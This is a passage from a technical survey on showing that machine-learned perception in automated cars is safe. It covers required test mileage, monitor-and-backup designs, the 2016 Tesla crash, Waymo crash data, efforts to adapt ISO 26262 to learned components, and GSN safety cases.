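Koopman and Wagner called these test lengths optimistic. The formula assumes that the test driving is representative, but three billion hours in Phoenix would reveal almost nothing about driving in snow. It also assumes that failures are independent, but the first icy morning of the year could affect every car in a city at once. In Varshney's terms, the calculation covers risk under a known distribution and leaves out epistemic uncertainty about conditions missing from the test.

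### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, counted miles instead of hours and used American drivers as the benchmark. The two pairs of authors worked separately. Koopman (2016) said in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that his paper was finished before the RAND report became public.

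American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial that ends with or without a death. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death and *C* is the desired confidence, the number of miles without a death has to be

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, this gives 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or 274.8 million miles, so their figure of 275 million is correct. It is again about three times the distance Americans drove per death, which was about 92 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, 100 cars driving around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

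Their other two calculations allow for deaths during the test. One gives the number of miles needed to estimate a car's failure rate to within 20 percent. The other gives the number needed for an 80 percent chance of showing that a car is safer than human drivers, if it really is 20 percent safer.

| Miles needed, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
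| To match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. That was almost enough to draw conclusions about crashes in general, but far too few miles to draw any about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before they put cars on sale.

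The human benchmark is also uncertain. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that accounting for this uncertainty would increase the required mileage further.

Koopman and Wagner's target is far stricter than RAND's. At 25 mph, their million cars would drive 25 billion miles in 1,000 days. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would kill about 270 people over that distance, while the target allows one catastrophic failure. Showing that cars are as safe as human drivers takes much less evidence than showing that their safety is closer to that of aircraft, but a test fleet in 2016 could not gather even the smaller amount.

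In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumption of only 100 test cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair correction to the estimate of 400 years, but it does not help a developer who wants the evidence before release, because 100,000 cars are already a commercial fleet.

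### Training data as requirements

Long tests are more of an obstacle because developers would probably have to repeat them, for reasons Koopman and Wagner explain in their account of machine learning.

Since a learned component has no written specification to test against, Koopman and Wagner treated its training data as the requirements. They concluded that the data are safety-critical and that someone would have to show the data were complete. A tester who could notice that wheelchairs were missing from a list of requirements can't read through a million images the same way.

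Suppose the developers discover that their detector misses people in wheelchairs. In an ordinary program, they might add a rule and show from the code that the rest of the program still works as before. With a neural network, they add images of people in wheelchairs and train it again, which can change every parameter. The new network may detect people in wheelchairs but miss more cyclists. A small change to the data can therefore force the developers to validate the whole component again and restart their count of failure-free miles. A test fleet of 100 cars that received new software every month would drive about 1.8 million miles between updates, less than half the distance RAND's calculation requires for injuries.

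Pedestrians in wheelchairs were also Koopman and Wagner's example of an accidental correlation. If nearly everyone in the training images is walking, a network could learn to detect the movement or shape of legs, which would also work for nearly everyone in the test images. Testers couldn't see this by reading the network's parameters. They would find the mistake only if they thought of wheelchairs, and then they would probably have included wheelchair users in the training data.

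Even careful data collection will miss some cases, because nobody has seen them yet. Koopman and Wagner compared this to the problem of induction, in which no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. People also cannot reliably judge which cases a network will treat as similar, since it may respond quite differently to two images that look the same to a person.

Koopman and Wagner recommended that testers create some black swans deliberately by feeding faulty data into the software, which software engineers call robustness testing. A project at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre had used this method on autonomous vehicles and found programs that crashed on impossible numbers, accepted out-of-date sensor data, or failed when the clock jumped backwards. Koopman and Wagner reported that it often found defects that long field tests had missed, but these were mostly errors in ordinary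 code. The method works well for faulty inputs such as a corrupted laser scan, but much less well for valid inputs that testers may not think to include, such as a wheelchair.

Many route planners also generate candidate paths at random and pick the best. The same test can then give different results on different runs, so passing it once proves little.

### A learned component with a monitor

Koopman and Wagner thought the learned component would remain difficult to certify. They proposed designing the rest of the car so that this component would not need certification.

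The first step is to divide the driving software in two. One part, called the actuator, decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. (The word normally means a motor or a brake cylinder.) The actuator can use machine learning, and it can have a low ASIL because the design assigns all the safety requirements to the other part. If the actuator chooses badly, the ride should be slow or uncomfortable but not dangerous.

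The other part is the monitor, an ordinary program developed to a high ASIL. It checks whether the car's state and the actuator's commands stay within a safety envelope, a set of states or actions known to be safe. If they do not, it shuts the actuator down. An unmanned vehicle called APD had used such a monitor to shut itself down when it went too fast.

The monitor can be much simpler than the actuator. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second takes half a second to start braking, then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It travels 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect and another 18.75 metres before it stops. At this speed, the monitor can follow a single rule and brake whenever the clear distance ahead falls to about 26 metres, without planning a route or predicting where a cyclist will turn. Engineers can write this rule down, trace it to a hazard and test it at every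 speed, as the V model requires. The envelope also gives testers a clear standard for passing or failing the actuator in a stress test.

Shutting down the actuator creates a new problem if the car is moving and nobody is ready to take the wheel. The system has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure, at least for a while. Koopman and Wagner proposed a simple backup to carry out what they called a "safing mission", bringing the car to the side of the road or to a stop in its lane. They compared this to diverting an aircraft to the nearest airport. The backup only has to work for a few seconds, so it is unlikely to break down in that time.

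In an invented example, the main system shuts down once every 1,000 hours, the backup breaks down once every 10,000 hours, and a safing mission lasts ten seconds. The backup will then fail in about one mission in 3.6 million, so both will fail together only once in 3.6 billion hours. This meets the target of a billion hours between failures, although neither part is nearly that reliable. The main attraction of the design is that developers can measure one failure in 10,000 hours with an affordable test.

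The last step is to limit where the car operates. Developers might begin with dry motorways in daylight and add rain, darkness and city streets as they gather evidence. Each restriction reduces the number of situations that the training data and the envelope have to cover.

### Weaknesses of the design

The monitor still needs perception. Enforcing a speed limit requires only a wheel sensor, but the 26-metre rule requires measuring the clear distance ahead. If the monitor takes that distance from the same network that failed to detect a pedestrian, it will register the road as clear and let the car continue. A monitor with its own radar or laser scanner has an easier task, because it can detect an object without classifying it. It must still distinguish a person from an overhead sign or a cloud of exhaust, and somebody has to show that it does so at a high ASIL.

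The favourable arithmetic also depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 shutdowns of the main system, the same cause also disables the backup. It might be a loss of power, low sun in both cameras, or a mistake that two teams made because they read the same specification. The two systems would then fail together once every million hours, a thousand times the target rate, instead of once every 3.6 billion hours. To rule this out, engineers would need evidence about very rare shared causes, which, for the same reason as before, road testing cannot supply.

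Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than if it had kept going. If false alarms made the monitor stop each car once every 100 hours, a fleet driving a million hours a day would make 10,000 unnecessary stops a day. If only one in 100,000 of those stops caused a death, they would cause 100 deaths in 1,000 days, though the monitor was meant to keep catastrophic failures to one. Engineers can loosen the envelope to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then react later to real dangers.

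The design is still useful despite these objections. A simple monitor that catches most of the actuator's errors is much better than no monitor, and engineers can analyse a stopping rule much more thoroughly than a network. But the monitor and the backup need their own safety argument, part of which concerns perception.

### The Tesla crash of May 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and its driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

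The driver was using Autopilot, which combined cruise control that adjusts to the traffic with automatic steering within the lane. This is Level 2 automation, so the driver was supposed to watch the road. The weather was clear, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but neither the car nor its driver braked. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

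The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

According to the NTSB, Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect, and none of the companies it asked had designed their emergency brakes for crossing traffic. The crash therefore falls outside ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, because a man died although nothing had malfunctioned.

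In the terms of Koopman and Wagner's design, the driver was the car's only effective monitor. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor at supervising automation, and it considered pressure on the steering wheel a poor measure of whether someone is watching the road. The car would brake for an object that its software could not classify as a vehicle only if both forward sensors, the camera and the radar, detected it. This rule prevented some false alarms, but it also meant that the sensors did not work as independent channels, because a miss by either one would keep the car from braking.

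Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software did little to enforce this. The crash happened on a road with ordinary junctions and driveways, where the software would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers make such systems unavailable outside the conditions they were designed for. If a driver ignored every warning, Autopilot stopped the car in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. The NTSB expected that more advanced systems would leave the lane first.

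*On the Safety of Machine Learning* contains two errors about this crash. Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote that it led to "the death of the truck driver", but it was the driver of the car who died. They also called it the first known fatality in over 130 million miles of testing, but Tesla's statement, as quoted by Fortune (2016), referred to 130 million miles "where Autopilot was activated". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* quotes the company as saying that Autopilot was off by default and that owners had to acknowledge it was in a "public beta phase" before turning it on. Customers drove these miles where and when they chose, with a person responsible for supervising, and no one had planned the journeys as a representative test.

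Tesla compared Autopilot's one death in 130 million miles with one per 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reprinted the comparison and warned that there was too little data for a meaningful statement. The warning was right, because a single death over that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 23 million miles, four times worse than the national average, to one per 5 billion. The national average also includes motorcycles and old cars, and covers kinds of road where few people would have used Autopilot.

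### Driverless mileage by 2026

Ten years later, much better data exist. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports about 271 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The difference was 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Although three is a small number, the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

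The evidence on less severe crashes is even stronger, because there are more of them. Waymo counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries, regardless of fault, a reduction of 82 percent. Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer crashes with injuries at intersections. These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock's table, in which showing even a modest improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles.

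Waymo compiled these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. The institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. A faulty benchmark could change the size of the reduction, but the human crash rate would have to be several times too high to reverse the result.

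For deaths, Waymo's total of 271 million miles is very close to RAND's requirement of 275 million, but that requirement applies only if nobody died. With a single death, it rises to about 435 million miles. RAND's figure is also based on the average for all American roads, while Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with injuries, so a large reduction there makes fewer deaths likely but does not establish a separate death rate.

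Waymo's miles are strong evidence about the five cities during the period in which it collected them, but weaker evidence about a snowy city or the next version of the software. A developer can reasonably expect a small update to keep most of the benefit, but only by relying on engineering judgement and other tests as well as the mileage.

Kalra and Paddock were right that this evidence would come too late to justify the first release, since most of it comes from a service that was already carrying passengers. It is also still far short of Koopman and Wagner's stricter target of three billion hours. At 25 mph, 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours, less than half of one percent of that target.

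## From 2012 to 2018, testing ISO 26262 against learned components

A test fleet cannot drive enough miles to show that a car is safe before it goes on sale, so much of the evidence has to come from how its makers developed it. ISO 26262 prescribes this development in detail. Between 2012 and 2018, several groups of engineers examined how much of the standard a learned component could meet.

### A gap in the V model

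In 2012, soon after the standard's first edition came out, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at Bosch and TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, published *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. The paper examined functional insufficiency in systems that have to interpret the traffic around them. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the intended function that can cause harm even when nothing has malfunctioned.

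One of their examples is an airbag that should open in an accident and otherwise stay closed. Its software cannot detect "an accident" directly, so engineers specify a certain acceleration in a certain direction. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case in 2009 in which a pothole had produced that acceleration. The software opened the airbag, as its specification required, and this led to an accident.

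Spanfelner and colleagues thought this ambiguity mattered little in practice, because it affects only a narrow range of accelerations that engineers can analyse in advance. Recognising objects is harder, because developers have no complete description of them and must fit a general type of function to labelled samples. Even thousands of hours of labelled video cover only a small part of all driving situations and leave the rest unspecified. The chosen type of function may also be wrong. For example, a straight line can pass close to a few points on a wave, but no slope will make it follow the wave further along.

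With a learned component, the specifications on the left side of the V model no longer connect the software to the safety goal. The software requirements describe a general-purpose network and a training algorithm, and both could be the same whether the system detects pedestrians or sorts parcels. Unit tests can show that each neuron, a small calculating unit in the network, works correctly, but Spanfelner and colleagues considered such tests "of little use" for showing that the system meets its safety goal.

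They proposed to keep ISO 26262 for everything engineers can specify, and to treat functional insufficiencies the way the standard treats random hardware failures, by estimating how often they occur. For a camera, developers would list the factors that impair recognition, test combinations of them, and calculate the rate of false detections with a stated level of confidence. They would use that rate to estimate how often the whole system violates its safety goal, compare the estimate with an accepted rate, and keep checking it after the car went on sale.

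Their worked example is an emergency brake whose radar cannot measure height, so it may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car. The developers could make the brake ignore stationary objects, or they could show that a can lies at the critical angle and distance so rarely that the risk is tolerable.

The test lengths that Koopman and Wagner later calculated are a problem for this plan. It also lets developers neglect sufficiently rare combinations of factors, which is risky when there are many such combinations. If each of 1,000 combinations occurs in one drive in a million, about one drive in 1,000 will include one of them.

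### Five areas that needed changes

Salay and colleagues made the problem concrete by asking how one would specify what a pedestrian is. They cited psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. If so, some driving functions may require machine learning, and the standard has to accommodate it. They reviewed all ten parts of the standard and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one.

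Hazard analysis was one of them. A driver who thinks the automation is more capable than it is may stop watching the road. ISO 26262 already requires engineers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but Salay and colleagues found this too simple, because long use of automation can also make drivers less skilled and less able to step in. They recommended widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from how people and the vehicle interact, even when nothing has malfunctioned. That definition would cover the Florida crash of 2016, but it would not clearly cover a driverless car that fails to detect a woman in an unusual coat.

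The standard also requires engineers to trace how faults, such as a wrong line of code, lead to failures, or wrong behaviour. Faults in learned components include bad training data and an unsuitable network layout, and Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard require tools designed to find them. They did not consider the failures new, since most software fails by giving a wrong output for some input, and they thought the existing rules also covered a component that exploits a badly designed reward. But a wrong output from an ordinary program normally comes from a mistake that someone can repair, whereas a learned component can be wrong about some inputs even if nobody made a mistake in the data, the layout or the training. Salay and colleagues themselves assumed that a learned component would fail periodically.

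They recommended different training-set rules for different tasks. If engineers can specify a task completely, the standard could require them to program it. For perception, it should accept machine learning and require only a partial specification, along with a specification of the training data and a measure of how well the data cover the possible inputs. They doubted that better data alone could make the error rate acceptable at high ASILs. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so ten conditions with ten values each give ten billion combinations.

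They therefore wanted the standard to require fault tolerance as well. A car could have a safety envelope, or two pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, whose disagreement would reveal a possible error. The comparison works only if at least one detector is right.

Their most restrictive recommendation concerned end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into driving commands. In 2016, NVIDIA engineers had trained such a network to steer from camera images, without separate software for detecting lanes or planning a path. ISO 26262 calls for small components with clear functions, so that an assessor can understand the system piece by piece. An end-to-end network may develop an internal structure during training, but that structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. In some cases, end-to-end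 learning also needs exponentially more training data.

In their analysis, Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. They made this recommendation much stronger in their conclusion, where they wanted the standard to allow machine learning only in individual components. Some later driving systems would have broken that rule.

### Counting the usable techniques

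The last of the five areas was the list of techniques that the standard recommends for developing software. Salay and colleagues counted 75, of which 34 apply to single units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. Having advised against end-to-end learning, they assumed that people would still program the architecture, and reported results for the 34 unit-level techniques. They gave each technique one of three ratings:

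| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Works on a learned component as it is | Testing with values at the boundaries of the permitted range |
| Adaptable | Works after some changes | Walking through the implementation with colleagues |
| Inapplicable | Makes sense only for program code | Never using one variable name for two purposes |

Most of the usable techniques treat the component as a black box, so it doesn't matter how it was built. Fault injection is an exception because testers have to introduce faults inside the component. In a neural network, they can do this by breaking connections or changing parameters at random.

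About 40 percent of the 34 techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply. Ten of the 34 are design principles, such as avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), and these probably make up most of the 14.

A substantial share of the techniques remained usable, especially among those that the standard "highly recommends". But Salay and colleagues found that the usable ones were concentrated at the lower ASILs, where the safety risk is lowest. This is probably because the standard highly recommends more techniques at higher ASILs, and many of the additions, such as analysing the order in which a program executes its instructions, concern code.

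Their chart shows percentages, though, so the number of usable techniques need not fall. Suppose the standard highly recommends 10 techniques at ASIL A, 6 of them usable, and 27 at ASIL D, 9 of them usable. The usable share drops from 60 to 33 percent, but developers have three more usable techniques at ASIL D. The number they cannot use grows faster, from 4 to 18.

Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the intent of each technique instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to make code clear so that people notice mistakes. The standard could call for any accepted technique that increases clarity, and neural network developers could then look for one that suits networks. This would also help programmers who use less common kinds of programming language, which the current list fits badly.

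### Scoring verification and testing

The following year, Salay and Czarnecki assessed every software requirement in the standard and counted 83 methods. Eight are coding guidelines, such as naming conventions and style guides. Without these the total is 75, with 34 at unit level, so the 2017 count apparently left out the guidelines.

They then considered two obstacles separately: a component may lack a specification, or it may not be interpretable, meaning that people cannot follow how it works inside. They calculated how much verification and testing would remain in each case. In their scheme, verification means examining a design or an implementation, for instance by inspecting code, while testing means running it. The score for ASIL *a* is

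S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), summed over all methods m of one type

*C*(*m*) is 1 if the method still works and 0 otherwise. *R*(*m*, *a*) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. The final score is the average over the four ASILs.

Three invented verification methods show how this works:

| Method | What it needs | Weight at ASIL A and B | Weight at ASIL C and D |
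|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the design with the specification | A specification | 1 | 2 |
| Read through the implementation | Interpretability | 2 | 1 |
| Check the format of the outputs | Neither | 1 | 2 |

Without a specification, the second and third methods can still be used. The score is (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75 at ASIL A and B, and (1 + 2)/5 = 0.60 at C and D, for an average of 0.675. With a specification but an opaque implementation, the first and third can still be used, and the scores are 0.50 and 0.80, for an average of 0.65. An unweighted count would give two thirds in both cases.

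For the methods in ISO 26262, Salay and Czarnecki obtained these scores:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Opacity hardly affects testing, because a tester who knows the right answer can check the component's output without seeing how it was produced. Opacity rules out about three quarters of verification, much of which consists of people or tools examining the implementation. A missing specification rules out about half of testing and half of verification.

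A camera-based pedestrian detector usually has both problems, a case the table leaves out. Its score in each column cannot exceed the lower figure, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing would remain.

These scores cannot be compared with the 40 percent from 2017. That figure is an unweighted share of the unit-level techniques, including rules for writing code. The scores cover only verification and testing methods, and give more weight to those that the standard highly recommends.

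Neither figure measures how much assurance is lost. Some inapplicable techniques guard against mistakes that a network cannot contain. Its trained parameters include no pointers, for example, so developers lose nothing when they cannot apply a rule limiting pointers. Other techniques may matter far more than their weights indicate. Suppose a program has 100 faults and the standard recommends three methods equally. Reading the code finds 80 faults, and the other two methods find 10 each. If engineers can no longer read the code, the score is still 0.67, but they find only 20 faults. If they lose the other two methods instead, the score falls to 0.33, yet they find 80. The counts show how much of the standard an assessor could still apply, which is useful to a committee revising the standard but is a poor guide to how dangerous the component is.

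### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki wrote twelve new requirements for learned components and adapted several existing ones. Before using machine learning, developers would have to show that they could not program the function acceptably. For example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and radar or a laser scanner with ordinary software can meet it. The obstacle requirement is stricter, since every pedestrian is also an obstacle, and it is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting people, but not if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

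If the function does need machine learning, developers would have to write the strongest partial specification they can. This is a formal statement that limits the component's output for a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, without fixing every output. For a detector *F* that answers yes or no to an image *I*, it can take two forms:

I satisfies a sufficient condition ⇒ F(I) = yes

F(I) = yes ⇒ I satisfies a necessary condition

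Under their sufficient condition, a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is a pedestrian. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't meet it but is still a pedestrian. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet (2.4 metres), so the software can reject anything taller.

A partial specification may also list changes to the input that should not affect the output. If *g* is such a change, for instance adding snow to the picture, then

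F(g(I)) = F(I)

Developers could use these statements to check the training data, guide the training, test the finished model and monitor it on the road. Salay and Czarnecki suggested using software to add snow to labelled pictures, producing new training examples with known labels.

Even simple conditions have exceptions. A shop-window mannequin has the required limbs, so Salay and Czarnecki suggested a further rule about context to exclude it. If the software treats a father and the child on his shoulders as one object, the pair might exceed 8 feet when the child raises her arms. Salay and Czarnecki also said that moving the picture one pixel to the right should never affect the output, but this rule needs a limit because 752 such moves would take a pedestrian out of SMIRK's image entirely.

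They acknowledged a deeper difficulty with the sufficient condition, which defines a pedestrian by legs, arms and a head. Nobody can completely specify what a leg looks like in an array of pixels either. They suggested describing the body instead as a jointed frame that software can match against an image. One such method had already detected pedestrians successfully, though it too learned partly from examples.

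### Data requirements and redundancy

Because a partial specification leaves so much undefined, Salay and Czarnecki also wanted a specification for the data. It would require the data to cover the range of possible inputs, with extra examples where an error would be most dangerous. Developers would have to quantify aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the data, justify any model that is less interpretable than it needs to be, and analyse whether the loss function represents safety. Several of these requirements turn Varshney's proposals into steps that an assessor can check.

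For the remaining errors, they described six designs, most of which add a second source of judgement. In one, a car relies on its learned detector but switches to a cruder rule when the detector's confidence is low, treating every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. The car would then brake for some bins and signposts. The design fails if the detector is wrong with high confidence, because the car doesn't switch to the cruder rule.

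They also looked for substitutes that would serve the same purpose as existing methods. Under ISO 26262, testers measure how much of a program's code their tests have executed, to find untested parts. For networks, researchers had proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. The objection that Spanfelner and colleagues raised in 2012 also applies to neuron coverage, since a test set could activate every neuron without including anyone in a wheelchair.

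Work on adapting the standard was still under way in 2025, when Iyenghar, in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, proposed adding life cycle phases for machine learning.

### Opinions in industry

Salay and his colleagues worked from the text of the standard, while researchers in Sweden consulted practitioners. In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson (2018), Markus Borg and Cristofer Englund reported a small exploratory study based on interviews and workshop discussions. They concluded that ISO 26262 critically needed three adaptations before engineers could develop learned components in compliance with it. In a doctoral thesis, Henriksson (2023) described the study's contribution as pointing out the lack of standard techniques for making machine learning safer.

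Borg and Englund also took part in SMILE, a larger project under a programme funded jointly by the Swedish government and the automotive industry (Englund, Borg and Duran, *SMILE*, 2017). The project's members, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, held six workshops. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) combined the workshop results with a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners from July and August 2017.

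Of the 49 respondents, 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that machine learning would be important in their organisation's safety-critical products, and 29 said their organisation found it particularly difficult to verify and validate. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared.

Robustness stood out among the challenges, with 29 respondents rating it "extremely important". The study defined robustness in the software engineers' sense, but workshop participants often used the word to mean "something you can trust". When they discussed a camera that detects animals, they wanted it to work at dusk, in rain and in sun glare without missing animals or triggering unnecessary braking, which is closer to the machine learning sense. The high rating therefore shows that practitioners were worried about robustness, but they may have meant different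 things by it. Borg and colleagues called for a study of what the industry meant by the term.

Respondents found simulated test cases the most promising solution, with 18 calling them extremely promising. They had the least faith in probabilistic methods, followed by guidelines for the development process. These results are weak evidence against both of the main proposals of the period, since Spanfelner and colleagues relied on statistics and Salay and Czarnecki on process requirements. The evidence is weak because the researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, none of the 49 considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight reported knowing nothing about it.

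More important for ISO 26262, the literature review found that some papers described the difficulty of specifying what a learned component should do, but none of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed it. The papers appeared mainly in two waves, the first from 2002 to 2007, when aerospace engineers studied neural networks for flight control, and the second from 2013, mostly about cars. Borg and colleagues recommended that carmakers learn from the aerospace work.

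They also concluded that the industry probably needed new standards rather than incremental updates to ISO 26262. Workshop participants could not agree on how to apply even the standard's basic terms. They asked what complete test coverage would mean for a network, and whether to treat a wrong classification as a software error or something like a random hardware failure.

### Rigour and error rates

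Whether a fault is classed as a software error or a hardware failure affects what counts as evidence. For hardware, ISO 26262 sets numerical targets, because parts wear out and fail at random. For software, it relies on what Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, which holds that the remaining risk is acceptable if developers work with adequate rigour. The standard doesn't require anyone to measure the program's error rate. This is reasonable for ordinary code, because a programmer can remove a mistake once a test has revealed it.

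The standard treats every failed software test as serious, at all ASILs, and requires someone to assess it. This is impractical for a learned component. SMIRK is allowed to miss 7 percent of pedestrians, so it could pass a test with 10,000 pedestrians and still leave its developers 700 failures to assess.

Rigour probably lowers the error rate in some ways, for instance by leading developers to collect broader training data. But some of the steps it requires only record what the developers did. SMIRK's long and careful safety case does not make its network better at recognising a person lying on the road. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that engineers had not yet agreed on best practices for machine learning. None of the studies described here compared the error rates of components developed with more and less rigour, so the principle was an assumption for learned components.

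Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to derive a maximum error rate from the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), although ISO 26262 gives no such figures for software. At ASIL D, its target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. For a detector processing ten images a second, the same target would allow fewer than one dangerous failure in 3.6 trillion images. Missing a person in one image rarely causes a crash, because another image follows a tenth of a second later, but a detector that misses a person once is likely to miss the same person again.

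Developers can measure common errors directly. If a detector misses 7 percent of pedestrians, a test with 1,000 pedestrians will usually show between 54 and 86 misses, however carefully the team worked. Developers need the assurance principle for errors too rare to measure, but the principle is also hardest to check for those errors.

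## From 2017 to 2019, safety cases for learned perception

Engineers can justify a component from first principles rather than by following a standard clause by clause. They work out what could go wrong, then give reasons and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. British law moved in this direction in the 1970s. Until then, it contained many detailed safety rules that were hard to keep current with new technology (Stroud, 2026). The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a general goal and left companies to show how they met it, which led to wider use of safety cases.

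A learned pedestrian detector is a natural candidate for this approach because the detailed rules in ISO 26262 fit it badly. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) outlined what such a safety case might contain.

### Earlier criteria for neural networks

Kurd and Kelly, at the University of York, had tried something similar in 2003. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, they proposed four criteria for a safe network. It should compute the intended function, or at least a safe part of it. Its behaviour should stay predictable and repeatable as it learns, so that new training does not make correct answers wrong. It should tolerate faulty inputs, and it should never produce a hazardous output.

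Kurd and Kelly wanted evidence about the network itself, because a record of careful development does not show what the network does. They also thought that tests were not enough for the first criterion and that engineers had to analyse the network's internal workings. They therefore designed networks that people could analyse, and wrote some of the papers with Jim Austin. These networks store their knowledge as fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "hot" or "fast". *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied the idea to jet engines, and *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) developed another version.

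Engineers can read and check an engine controller's rules because it has only a few named inputs, such as temperature and speed. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and nobody has written usable rules for recognising people from them, so Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann needed other kinds of evidence.

### Linking claims to evidence

Kurd and Kelly drew their criteria in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram for safety arguments that came out of research at York in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The engineers claim that the pump is "adequately safe" for "routine use" and define both terms. Their strategy is then to deal with each hazard separately. The pump has three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high,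 and infection), so this produces three smaller claims. The engineers keep dividing claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann used the same notation for a neural network that finds objects in camera images:

| Element | Shape in GSN | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable |
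| Context C1 | Rounded rectangle | The detector's functional and performance requirements |
| Assumptions A1 to A3 | Oval | Conditions that must hold for the argument to work |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Deal with each cause of functional insufficiency |
| Goals G2 to G6 | Rectangle | The detector copes with each cause |
| Evidence | Circle | Test results, analyses of the data and so on |

G1 covers only functional insufficiencies. Broken hardware and programming errors need a separate argument, for which ISO 26262 is still suitable.

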